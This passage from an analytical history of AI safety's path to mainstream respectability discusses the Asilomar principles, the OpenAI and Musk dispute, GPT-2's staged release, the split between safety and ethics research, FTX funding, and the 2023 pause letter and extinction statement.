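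In the same announcement the institute called the principles "the most widely adopted effort of their kind" and said that research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI had endorsed them. It now describes them as among the earliest sets of AI principles. They weren't the first, since the organisers had started from other people's reports. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who signed the principles, mentions efforts by Stanford, the engineering association IEEE and the White House in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017). He liked the Asilomar list because it resembled a "meta-analysis" of the others.

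Dozens of other sets of AI principles followed. In *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of principles and guidelines and found that most had appeared after 2016. They sorted the contents under eleven headings. Transparency was the most common, in 73 of the documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68. Privacy appeared in 47, and no heading appeared in all 84.

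None of the eleven headings is about superintelligence or the loss of human control. Most of the principles in Asilomar's ethics group would fit under these headings, but there is no heading for the longer-term group, which was the unusual part of the list. The popularity of AI principles with companies and governments is therefore weak evidence that they accepted the concern with extinction. The overlap also doesn't prove that later authors took their ideas from Asilomar, since its organisers had collected many of the same ideas from earlier documents.

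### Objections and replies

Alexander, who enjoyed the conference enormously, called most of the principles "generic platitudes". Lin raised more specific problems. Principle 21 says that planning for a risk should be "commensurate" with its expected impact, and he asked how anyone would work that out. Take his example of a catastrophe with a probability of 0.000001 per cent, or one in a hundred million. If it would kill the 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the expected toll is

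0.00000001 × 7,500,000,000 = 75 deaths

which would justify only a modest effort. But if the calculation includes the people who would never be born, and Bostrom has used 10¹⁶ as a low estimate of their number, the expected loss rises to 100 million lives. Two signatories could both accept the principle and disagree about the necessary effort by a factor of more than a million.

The two Asilomar principles on transparency cover only harm caused by AI and decisions in court. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) considered this much too narrow for a technology that, according to the same list, could transform life on Earth.

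The lack of enforcement worried Lin too. He said principles were much better than nothing, but he expected trouble if they were the "primary line of defense". He thought enforcement would be difficult because anyone who can write code can work on AI, whereas doctors and lawyers need a licence, which lets their professions impose a code of ethics. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) had described the principles more modestly, as "aspirational goals" and material for "vigorous discussion". That fairly answers critics who expected a regulation, but it fits awkwardly with the institute's later boast about how widely people had adopted the principles.

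The institute describes its conferences as "invite-only" on another page, *Asilomar AI Principles*. Alexander noticed that most of the participants were American or European, and that they lacked good contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia. This was a serious gap for a group that hoped to prevent an international race, and he asked any Chinese or Russian readers to get in touch.

In November the institute invited two critics onto its podcast for the episode *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017). Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argued that scientists who meet to assess a risk tend to define it so that the solution is technical. For superintelligence, he said, the answer is usually "more AI not less AI", and engineers supply it. He wanted democratic debate about the direction of technology. Maynard,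 a risk researcher who had been at Asilomar, said some technologists had told him they were worried about AI but hoped to solve the problems without telling the public, who might restrict their work. Conn, the host, wasn't convinced that openness would lead to restrictions.

Both critics also thought that speculative dangers were getting too much attention compared with problems such as algorithmic bias. This is a weak criticism of Asilomar, because only 5 of the 23 principles are in the longer-term group. Stilgoe's point about who decides is stronger. Lawyers and human-rights campaigners took part, but the institute had selected them, and the public could only choose whether to sign the finished list.

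### Race avoidance up to 2026

Several people at Asilomar went on to run rival AI companies. Altman took over OpenAI, Amodei co-founded Anthropic, Musk founded xAI, and Sutskever left OpenAI to start his own laboratory. The conference biographies, *Participants & Attendees* (2017), describe Altman first as the president of Y Combinator and Amodei as the co-author of a recent paper.

Attending the conference didn't commit anyone to the principles, but the institute names Musk and Hassabis among the signatories. Both came to lead companies at the forefront of AI. Founding a competitor doesn't breach principle 5, so it is fair to judge them by whether they cooperated on safety standards and avoided cutting corners.

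Hassabis's record is mixed. In July 2023 Google joined OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic in setting up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. This is the active cooperation the principle calls for, although it came more than six years later. But in March 2025 Google released its most capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to the public and published the accompanying safety information only weeks later.

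Musk did worse. His company, xAI, wasn't among the forum's founders, and it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. It published one the following month, after researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticised the omission.

OpenAI, whose research leaders had also endorsed the principles, wrote into its rules in April 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached conditions, including a public acknowledgement of the change, but the provision is still close to what principle 5 was meant to prevent, which is one company lowering its standards because another has. By 2026, leaders of several of these companies were calling for a slower pace, and with it much the same cooperation that the Asilomar participants had approved nine years earlier.

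## What the list leaves out between 2018 and early 2023

In January 2019 the Future of Life Institute returned to Puerto Rico for its third AI conference. The standard list includes the first two conferences but nothing between the second, at Asilomar, and the extinction statement of May 2023.

Some of the missing events fit the story of growing respectability well. *Timeline of AI safety* records a $55 million grant in 2019 to found a Georgetown University centre on security and emerging technology, and a 2020 edition of Russell's textbook with considerably more on alignment. But in the same period OpenAI took on investors and stopped sharing all its work, AI safety and AI ethics became hostile to each other, MIRI gave up on its main research, and one of the field's richest donors turned out to be a fraud. The *Timeline* is detailed enough to include a $4,500 grant, so it is useful for checking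 how much of this insiders chose to remember.

### OpenAI turns commercial

On 20 February 2018 OpenAI (2018) published a notice welcoming new donors, Tallinn among them. Halfway through, it mentioned that Musk was leaving the board because Tesla was becoming more focused on AI and his departure would remove a possible conflict of interest. The press repeated this explanation. Huddleston (2018) was headlined *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group*, a description of OpenAI that few editors would choose today. The four remaining directors included Karnofsky, whose organisation had given OpenAI $30 million the year before.

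The emails behind the notice came out because Musk later sued. In *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) says its leaders realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and that they and Musk agreed to set up a for-profit company. Musk then demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and to be chief executive. The talks collapsed in September. In January 2018 he told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he wanted to merge OpenAI into Tesla. In another account, OpenAI adds that he left saying Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself. Fortune (2023) calls the dispute a power struggle.

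OpenAI chose which emails to publish while it was defending itself in court, so they are not a neutral record. But one of them helps Musk. On 20 September 2017 he told his co-founders either to leave or to "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and refused to keep giving free money to what might become a start-up. In another, from January 2018, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground" and that keeping it meant trying their best to remain a non-profit. That email is awkward for OpenAI because it announced its for-profit company just over a year later.

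A jury in Oakland rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 after two hours of deliberation. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jurors found he had sued too late, and that they did not consider whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* likewise describes such a verdict as "a statement about timing".

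The *Timeline* omits Musk's exit. Its next entry on OpenAI is for April 2018, when the laboratory published a charter. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as people. It also said that safety concerns would probably lead it to publish less.

### The model that was too dangerous to release

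OpenAI acted on the second part of the charter ten months later. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write several plausible paragraphs in a row. A former OpenAI intern, who had spent part of 2016 searching an older system's output for a single believable sentence, wrote in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that he was "pretty shocked" by GPT-2's story about unicorns that speak English. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce spam and disinformation, so it released a much smaller one and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

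Many researchers thought the experiment was a publicity stunt. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* describes a flurry of articles about AI that was "too dangerous to release" and reproduces some of the mockery from Reddit. The decision was easy to mock because the company was called OpenAI. VentureBeat counted François Chollet, creator of a popular software library for neural networks, among the critics, and noted that other scientists could not fully check the results. The digital-rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected that hinting at dangers without evidence also carries risks.

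The case for caution was less about GPT-2 than about later models. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research would be sustainable only if laboratories considered how people might misuse their releases. Connor Leahy, who had built his own copy of GPT-2, decided that June not to publish it. Buck Shlegeris of MIRI had persuaded him that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that researchers needed to develop a habit of restraint before then.

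OpenAI meanwhile moved from withholding the full model to what it called a staged release. The first public version had been 8 per cent the size of the full model. In May OpenAI released one about a quarter of the full size, with larger ones to follow, while selected institutions studied the complete system. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI considered both the stages and the partnerships worth repeating. In November OpenAI released the full model, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse", according to The Verge (2019).

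The quiet ending was a poor test of the danger because the strongest official version had only just been released, although other teams had already reproduced it. Critics could still take it as proof that the danger had been imaginary. Nor did it vindicate OpenAI, which had predicted harm and found little. This was the first time a well-known laboratory had held back a product for safety reasons, and much of the profession had laughed. The *Timeline* lists the affair under "disclosure norms" and mentions the controversy but not the ridicule.

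### A cap on profits, and Anthropic

On 11 March 2019, less than a month after the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI set up a company, controlled by the non-profit's board, that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any further profit would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer. In 2022 Altman gave another justification for the structure in a text message that OpenAI later published: it "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety".

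The *Timeline* describes the new company in OpenAI's own terms, as a way to raise money "while including checks and balances to actualize their mission". This fairly summarizes what OpenAI intended, but the *Timeline* doesn't mention that the change divided people, even though its maintainers have updated it into 2025.

In late 2020 several safety researchers left OpenAI. Dario Amodei went with a group of colleagues, and OpenAI said that their new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors, and three of them, Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano, had left OpenAI by the end of January 2021. Christiano founded a small non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. Amodei, his sister Daniela, Olah and others founded Anthropic, which launched publicly in May 2021 with $124 million from investors led by Jaan Tallinn.

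The *Timeline* lists Anthropic first among the "new AI safety organizations" of 2021. Its founders did aim to make AI safer, and they published a good deal of safety research. But Anthropic was also a company, and in March 2023 it released a chatbot, Claude, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. The people at Asilomar had wanted AI teams to cooperate so that none would cut corners. By that standard, the split from OpenAI was at best a mixed success, however good the reasons for leaving, because it produced two competitors where there had been one.

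### Safety and ethics part ways

The other split began earlier. On 25 June 2016, four days after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, the *New York Times* published Kate Crawford's essay *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to affluent white men, who perhaps had little else to fear from machines, while software was already discriminating against other people. Her evidence included a ProPublica investigation from the month before, which found that a program American courts used to predict reoffending wrongly marked black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white ones.

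Crawford went to Asilomar six months later, so the two sides were still talking. But AI ethics was building its own institutions. AI Now was one, and an annual conference on fairness, accountability and transparency began in 2018. One of that year's papers, *Gender Shades* by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs that classify people's gender from photographs. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

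Google hired Gebru to lead its ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 the two wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others about the problems with very large language models, including the electricity they consume, the prejudices in their training text, and how easily readers mistake fluent output for understanding. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. She set conditions and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't meet them. On 2 December Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper had ignored relevant work and fell short of the company's standards. More than 2,000 employees signed a protest, and in February Google fired Mitchell too.

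Gebru's dismissal had nothing to do with existential risk, but it led many people in AI ethics to conclude that technology companies would fund criticism only until it touched an important product, and that they could tolerate talk of distant catastrophe. In late 2022 Gebru argued in *Wired* that effective altruism's version of AI safety was dangerous. The *Timeline* doesn't mention her dismissal, although it has an entry for the researchers who left OpenAI the same winter she was dismissed.

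### What each side had to say

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, set out the main complaint on each side. Critics from AI ethics make the "Distraction Argument". They say that money, talent and attention are limited, so devoting them to unlikely disasters takes them from people AI is already harming, mostly in marginalised groups. Fairness then has to wait until someone has dealt with the speculative risks, which Roytburg and Miller describe as "deferred justice".

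The complaint from the other direction is that engineers can't easily turn a demand for justice or inclusion into a change in how a model is built or trained. Roytburg and Miller call this the Scoping Argument. It is weaker than it looks, because AI safety has the same difficulty with "human values", and because *Gender Shades* gave companies a precise number to improve.

Many people in AI safety would explain their priorities more simply, by saying that extinction would be worse than anything else AI could do. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, therefore thinks the real disagreement is about whether the danger exists. AI Now's co-founder Meredith Whittaker has called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, the money should go elsewhere, but if she is wrong, it is reckless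 to ask the other side to stop talking about the danger. Crawford's point holds either way, since a narrow group of people still chooses which dangers to study.

Häggström began with a joke by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who joined OpenAI for a year in 2022 and discovered that the AI ethics and AI safety communities "despise each other". Aaronson compared them to the rival liberation fronts in a Monty Python film. Häggström expected equal hostility on both sides, but nearly all the demands for the other camp to be quiet came from AI ethics. He admits that he sympathizes more with AI safety. Another possible explanation for the imbalance is that AI safety had most of the attention by 2024, and people who have attention rarely ask others to be quiet.

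Whether concern about extinction takes attention from present harms is an empirical question. It does if the total amount of attention is fixed, but worry about one danger might also make people take AI more seriously in general, which could benefit AI ethics. Häggström describes two early studies that favour the second possibility. One found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in 2023, after existential risk had filled the news. But ChatGPT had made the public curious about every aspect of AI by then, so this could have happened without any help from AI safety. The other study was an experiment in which people who had first read about AI safety showed more support for dealing with the problems studied in AI ethics. Häggström considers the question open.

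The AI safety and AI ethics communities had some of the same complaints but didn't discuss them with each other. In July 2022 a LessWrong post proposed the word "safetywashing" for companies exaggerating their concern with safety. A commenter replied that people in AI ethics had been using the word since 2018, but mostly on Twitter, where nobody from LessWrong had picked it up.

### Measuring the gap

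Roytburg and Miller also tried to measure the separation. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 terms typical of AI safety and 102 typical of AI ethics. Nine of the conferences were on machine learning or language processing, and three were on ethics or security. A language model then discarded papers that didn't belong, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They scored each paper by the share of its safety and ethics terms that were safety terms, from 0 for pure ethics to 1 for pure safety. The two pure groups were almost the same size, and only 9.5 per cent of the papers were mixed.

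They then drew a network linking authors who had written a paper together. To keep it manageable, they included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Their main finding was that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp. If the authors in the two pure groups had chosen partners without regard to field, the figure would have been about 51 per cent.

The 83.1 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the calculation seems either to leave out the authors whose work is mixed, who make up 51 per cent of the network, or to assign each of them to a side. The figure is 73.5 per cent for safety authors alone and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors. These three numbers fit together exactly if, for every 100 ties between safety authors, there are about 77 between ethics authors and 36 between the two groups, which leaves no ties for the mixed authors. The mixed group is loosely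 defined, since a single paper with terms from both lists is enough to put a safety researcher in it. Even so, half the regular authors have used both vocabularies, so the field is not completely divided.

For their other measures, Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with copies in which they had shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random:

| Measure | Real network | Shuffled labels |
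|---|---|---|
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest routes between the camps that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| The same for the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |

The first row is decent evidence of a modest gap. Researchers in different camps are about a fifth less likely to be within five co-authors of each other than they would be by chance. The other two rows mostly reflect how co-authorship works in AI, where a few people write papers with many others. Roytburg and Miller use these rows to argue that contact between the camps depends on a small elite and could easily break down, but the shuffled networks depend on their elites almost as heavily. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of routes through the top 1 per cent fell to zero in both the real and the shuffled networks.

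As Roytburg and Miller acknowledge, co-authorship measures who works with whom, not who reads whom. Their data also start in 2020, so they can't show when the split happened or whether it is widening. They do establish that by the 2020s, AI safety and AI ethics were two professional circles with some overlap. Respectability in one didn't automatically count in the other.

### MIRI admits defeat

MIRI had moved half its team to machine learning in 2016, but within a year it had started a different programme. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its results secret by default, in case they helped people build dangerous systems. Outsiders who compared charities found MIRI's work hard to assess after that, and MIRI named the policy as one possible reason for a disappointing fundraiser in 2019. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $7.7 million in February 2020, the largest grant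 MIRI had ever received.

That December MIRI told its supporters that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Yudkowsky and Soares no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort, and they were looking for something more promising. Few research institutes admit this about their main project. But because MIRI had never published most of the work, other researchers couldn't learn where it had gone wrong or avoid the same mistakes.

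The admission didn't hurt MIRI's finances. In May 2021 it announced two gifts of cryptocurrency worth about $20 million in all, one anonymous and one from Vitalik Buterin, who co-created Ethereum. The *Timeline* records the grant of February 2020 and the gifts of May 2021 but not the admission between them.

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky went much further. In a LessWrong post called *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, he wrote that humanity would not solve alignment and would not even try very hard. He suggested that people stop aiming to survive and try to die with more dignity, which he defined mathematically. If p is the probability that humanity survives, then

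dignity = log₂(p ÷ (1 − p))

so anything that doubles the odds of survival earns one point. Raising the chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million is worth practically as much as raising it from one in three to one in two. This gave people who shared his pessimism a goal they could still make progress on. It was also meant to stop them from trying something desperate. Yudkowsky argued that people who tell themselves comforting stories about their chances are the ones who end up breaking ordinary moral rules, and that doing so would be undignified as well as useless.

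Because of the date, readers asked whether he was joking. He had raised the question in the post and given a deliberately evasive answer, but he said much the same thing in earnest over the following year.

Yudkowsky, the founder of the field, was giving up in the same years that, by Krueger's account, AI researchers really began to change their minds. Both can be true, since people can accept that a problem is serious without getting closer to solving it. But in the respectability story, progress means only acceptance, so Yudkowsky's despair has no place in it. The *Timeline* leaves out this post too.

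### FTX's money

For most of 2022 the community had more money than ever before. On 28 February the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched the FTX Future Fund, a charity that planned to give away at least $100 million that year. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, was a prominent effective altruist. By the end of June the fund had made 76 grants for AI, worth about $20 million, roughly three times what the Future of Life Institute had awarded in its 2015 competition.

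The grants were small compared with Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic. In April 2022 he led a round that raised $580 million for the company, most of it from FTX. In September the Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its views on how AI would develop and how much AI safety mattered.

FTX collapsed seven weeks later. On 10 November the fund's entire staff resigned, writing that it would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Another non-profit, Nonlinear, offered small emergency payments. Open Philanthropy invited stranded grantees to apply for help, but paused its own grants for long-term causes and expected to set a higher standard for future ones. FTX had used its customers' deposits to cover other spending. A year after the collapse, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years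 in prison. FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold its shares in Anthropic for about $1.3 billion, far more than FTX had paid, and used the proceeds to help repay its creditors.

The fifth milestone can be traced partly to this episode. In October 2023 the administrators asked the bankruptcy court for permission to demand records from the Center for AI Safety, which had received $6.5 million from FTX between May and September 2022. Administrators routinely look for money that creditors might recover, and the request didn't accuse the Center of taking part in the fraud. The *Timeline* dates the start of the Center's public activity to July and August 2022, so FTX's money arrived as the Center was getting started. Less than a year later, the Center published the statement on extinction risk.

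Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who have studied the community from outside, argue that FTX's money helped bring its ideas into the mainstream. This is plausible for the organisations that received the money, of which the Center is the best example, but less convincing for public opinion. FTX's Future Fund lasted less than nine months, and OpenAI released ChatGPT twenty days after the fund's staff resigned. Many of the people who became worried about AI that winter had used ChatGPT, and most had probably never heard of the fund.

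Insiders have recorded the collapse of FTX more thoroughly than any other setback of these years. At least nine of the *Timeline*'s entries for 2022 involve FTX, including those on the resignations and the emergency funds. The *Timeline* follows grants closely, so it could hardly leave out the failure of a major donor, but it omits the inquiry into the Center for AI Safety.

### Two embarrassments in January 2023

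On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an apology on his website for an email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996, when he was a student. In a discussion about the value of blunt speech, he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people and that he believed this to be true. He had also used a racial slur. He said in the apology that he had heard someone was searching the list's archive for embarrassing material, so he had decided to release the email himself.

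In his apology, Bostrom wrote that he completely repudiated the email and that it had not represented his views even at the time. He also wrote that whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups was outside his expertise, and he left the question to others. Many readers, including some effective altruists, thought this spoiled the apology because he had declined to reject the claim that made the email racist. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words. Oxford investigated and, according to a letter Bostrom later quoted, concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

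The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, but its troubles began before the controversy over the email. By the institute's own account, Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising funds in 2020.

A few days after Bostrom's apology, the Swedish anti-racist magazine *Expo* reported that the Future of Life Institute had issued a letter of intent, signed by Tegmark, promising $100,000 to a foundation connected with *Nya Dagbladet*, a far-right online newspaper. The institute publicly confirmed that it had initially favoured the foundation's application and issued the letter. It said that after a closer look at the applicant, it had rejected the proposal in November 2022, before journalists became involved, and had paid nothing. It also condemned Nazi and neo-Nazi groups.

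If the institute's dates are right, its checks worked, but it had put a promise in writing before finding out what the newspaper published. Anyone who read Swedish could have found that out in an afternoon, and Tegmark grew up in Sweden. The affair is evidence of carelessness, not of sympathy with the newspaper's politics.

The *Timeline*'s entries for that January are instead an interview with Altman and a new website that listed training courses. Both affairs are relevant to a history of how AI safety became respectable, because they badly damaged the reputations of Bostrom and the Future of Life Institute only months before the statement that is supposed to complete that history. Three of the five events on the standard list, the book and the two conferences, were the work of one or the other. The omission is still reasonably defensible, since neither affair had anything to do with how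 AI works or what it might do.

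## The extinction statement of May 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. OpenAI reported that the model had scored around the top 10 per cent of candidates on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10 per cent. The extinction statement, the last event on the standard list, came out eleven weeks after the release.

The Future of Life Institute dates its open letter on pausing AI development to 22 March, but the press only picked it up about a week later. On 29 March, *Time* published an article by Yudkowsky, who had refused to sign the letter because he thought its demand was far too small. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on training large models and thought governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. The White House press secretary's laugh, which Krueger described in April, was a response to a reporter's question about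 Yudkowsky's views.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May to speak freely about the danger of AI, which he had played down in 2014. On 16 May Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that AI could "go quite wrong" and asked for regulation. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on 30 May.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories didn't agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, under the supervision of outside auditors. The letter also called for new regulators, liability for harm, public funding for safety research and a way to track large stocks of computing power.

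The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained a few days later that the demand applied to a handful of companies, not to all AI research or to products already on the market. To support the demand, the signatories cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important for the most advanced projects to limit the growth of computing power, and replied, "That point is now."

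The dangers in the letter ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control over civilisation. Its first footnote listed Bostrom's book alongside the paper on large language models that had led to Gebru's departure from Google. Gebru and her co-authors didn't welcome the citation and answered that people and companies using AI now were causing the harm, and that talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from those people and companies.

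For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. The two MIT students sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. Almost none had seriously hoped for a six-month pause, and a large majority didn't expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

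They had signed anyway because they wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention. Peter Reiner, who studies neuroethics at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies some justification for being cautious. Others had given up on the companies and hoped to reach governments.

*Why They're Worried* is a course paper that wasn't peer reviewed, and about three quarters of the people the students approached didn't contribute. Signatories with doubts may have been especially keen to explain themselves. Still, a computer scientist signed a letter while rejecting almost all of it, so a signature doesn't necessarily mean that the signer agrees with the text.

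No leading laboratory announced a pause. Musk, the best-known signatory, had registered a new AI company, xAI, that same month.

### Twenty-two words

Krueger proposed a much shorter statement, and the Center for AI Safety, which had received millions of dollars from FTX the year before, organised it. The signatories declared in a single 22-word sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

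The statement was deliberately short. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the *New York Times* that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies. The pause letter had come close to offering a menu of 30 possible measures. Hendrycks thought such a menu would dilute the message, according to Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*.

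The sentence contains no probability. Someone who thought extinction more likely than not could sign it, and so could someone who put the chance at one in a thousand. With about 8 billion people alive, the lower figure still gives an expected toll of

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8 million deaths

which is somewhat more than the official worldwide count of deaths from Covid-19. A signature is therefore compatible with near certainty that humanity will survive.

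The statement also doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction. A system could escape human control, or a terrorist could use a chatbot to design a virus. Nor does the statement call for a particular response, which might be more research, a licensing scheme or a ban, or assign the job to anyone. A company head could sign it and reasonably claim that the company's safety team was already doing what it called for.

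The statement persuades mainly by comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Governments already spend money on both, and nobody thinks a minister odd for discussing them. But neither is very likely to kill everyone, so a reader can also take the comparison to mean that AI could cause a catastrophe short of extinction. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, read it that way. Two days after the launch, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't believe AI threatened humanity with extinction. When he signed, he had thought he was agreeing that AI belonged in the same category as the other two risks, and he admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction".

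DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was more than twice as long as the statement itself. The preamble is also more revealing, because it explains the statement's purpose. It says that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement should create "common knowledge" of how many experts share this concern. Common knowledge requires each person to know a fact and to know that the others know it. The Asilomar conference had served the same purpose in private, and the Center was now trying to achieve it publicly through the press.

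The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further than the statement itself. Its headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", whereas the signatories had agreed only that both deserved priority. The release also described the coalition as "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems, though signatures can't establish that the danger is real.

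### The signatories

More than 350 people had signed the statement by its launch, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. None of the three had signed the pause letter, and Roose reports that few people at the leading laboratories had. Hinton hadn't signed it either, though Bengio had, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

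Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had clear reasons to prefer the statement to the pause letter, which accused their companies of an "out-of-control race" and told them to stop their main project for half a year. The statement did not criticise them or require anything of them. Because they signed together, none of them had to admit alone that his product might be dangerous. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously expressed such worries only in private.

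The organisers first showed the sentence to a few eminent researchers, including Hinton, and it then spread through the laboratories. The published list of signatories has grown since. The Center sorts the names rather loosely into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", listing Amodei and a director of marketing science at Meta as scientists and Altman as a notable figure. No leader of Meta signed, nor did its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun.

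The scientists who signed include more than a hundred professors of AI, the people who wrote the standard AI textbook, and researchers behind every version of GPT. The other signatories include philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and Peter Singer, specialists in pandemics and nuclear weapons, a US congressman, a former president of Estonia, a former prime minister of Nepal, an Apollo astronaut and the musician Grimes.

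Some of the less famous names are better evidence of change. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009, signed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors, at least five of whom signed. At Asilomar in 2017, Scott Alexander had worried about the lack of contacts in China and Russia, but the 2023 list includes professors from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a research director from the Chinese company SenseTime and the chief of research at the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence.

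The standard list of milestones begins with Bostrom's book and ends with this statement. Bostrom wasn't among the signatories at the launch, although colleagues from his institute were.

### Why the statement is remembered

The two documents appeared within ten weeks of each other, and the same people often supported both. They differ in almost everything else:

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
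|---|---|---|
| Length | Just under 600 words, plus notes | 22 words |
| Dangers | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control, replacement by machines | Extinction |
| Demand | Stop training the largest models for at least six months | No specific action |
| Signatures early on | More than 1,000 | More than 350 |
| Prominent names | Musk, Bengio, Tegmark | Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei |
| Result | No leading laboratory announced a pause | Nothing that anyone could fail to do |

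The pause letter now has 31,810 signatures by the institute's count. Struckman and Kupiec give more than 50,000 within two months, perhaps including some the institute hadn't checked. The letter had more signatures and a clearer message than the extinction statement, and it came out two months earlier, so its absence from the standard list needs explaining.

One reason is who signed. In *Are AI luminaries too freaked out by their creation?*, Wright (2023) thought the statement had far more eminent AI people behind it, and a "lower clown quotient" because Musk hadn't signed. Another reason is that the story of AI safety's rise to respectability needs an ending in which the industry accepts the concern, and only the statement provides one.

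Another reason is that the pause letter visibly failed, since anyone could check in September 2023 whether the laboratories had paused for six months. The extinction statement contained no goal that could be checked this way, so its supporters can remember it as a success whatever happened next.

*Timeline of AI safety* features the pause letter in its highlights instead of the extinction statement, and there is a case for that choice. On the day the statement appeared, three of its critics began their reply by observing that this was the year extinction risk from AI "went mainstream". They noted that Downing Street had already invoked the risk and that a White House strategy document had mentioned it. The statement added to the attention that GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton had already attracted.

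### Urgency, power and the missing mechanism

Those critics were the philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), they accept that recent progress may have made a rogue system more likely, but they think a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They argue that if today's systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads who signed should shut down their data centres at once, but if the danger depends on some unpredictable scientific advance, harms that AI is already causing should come first.

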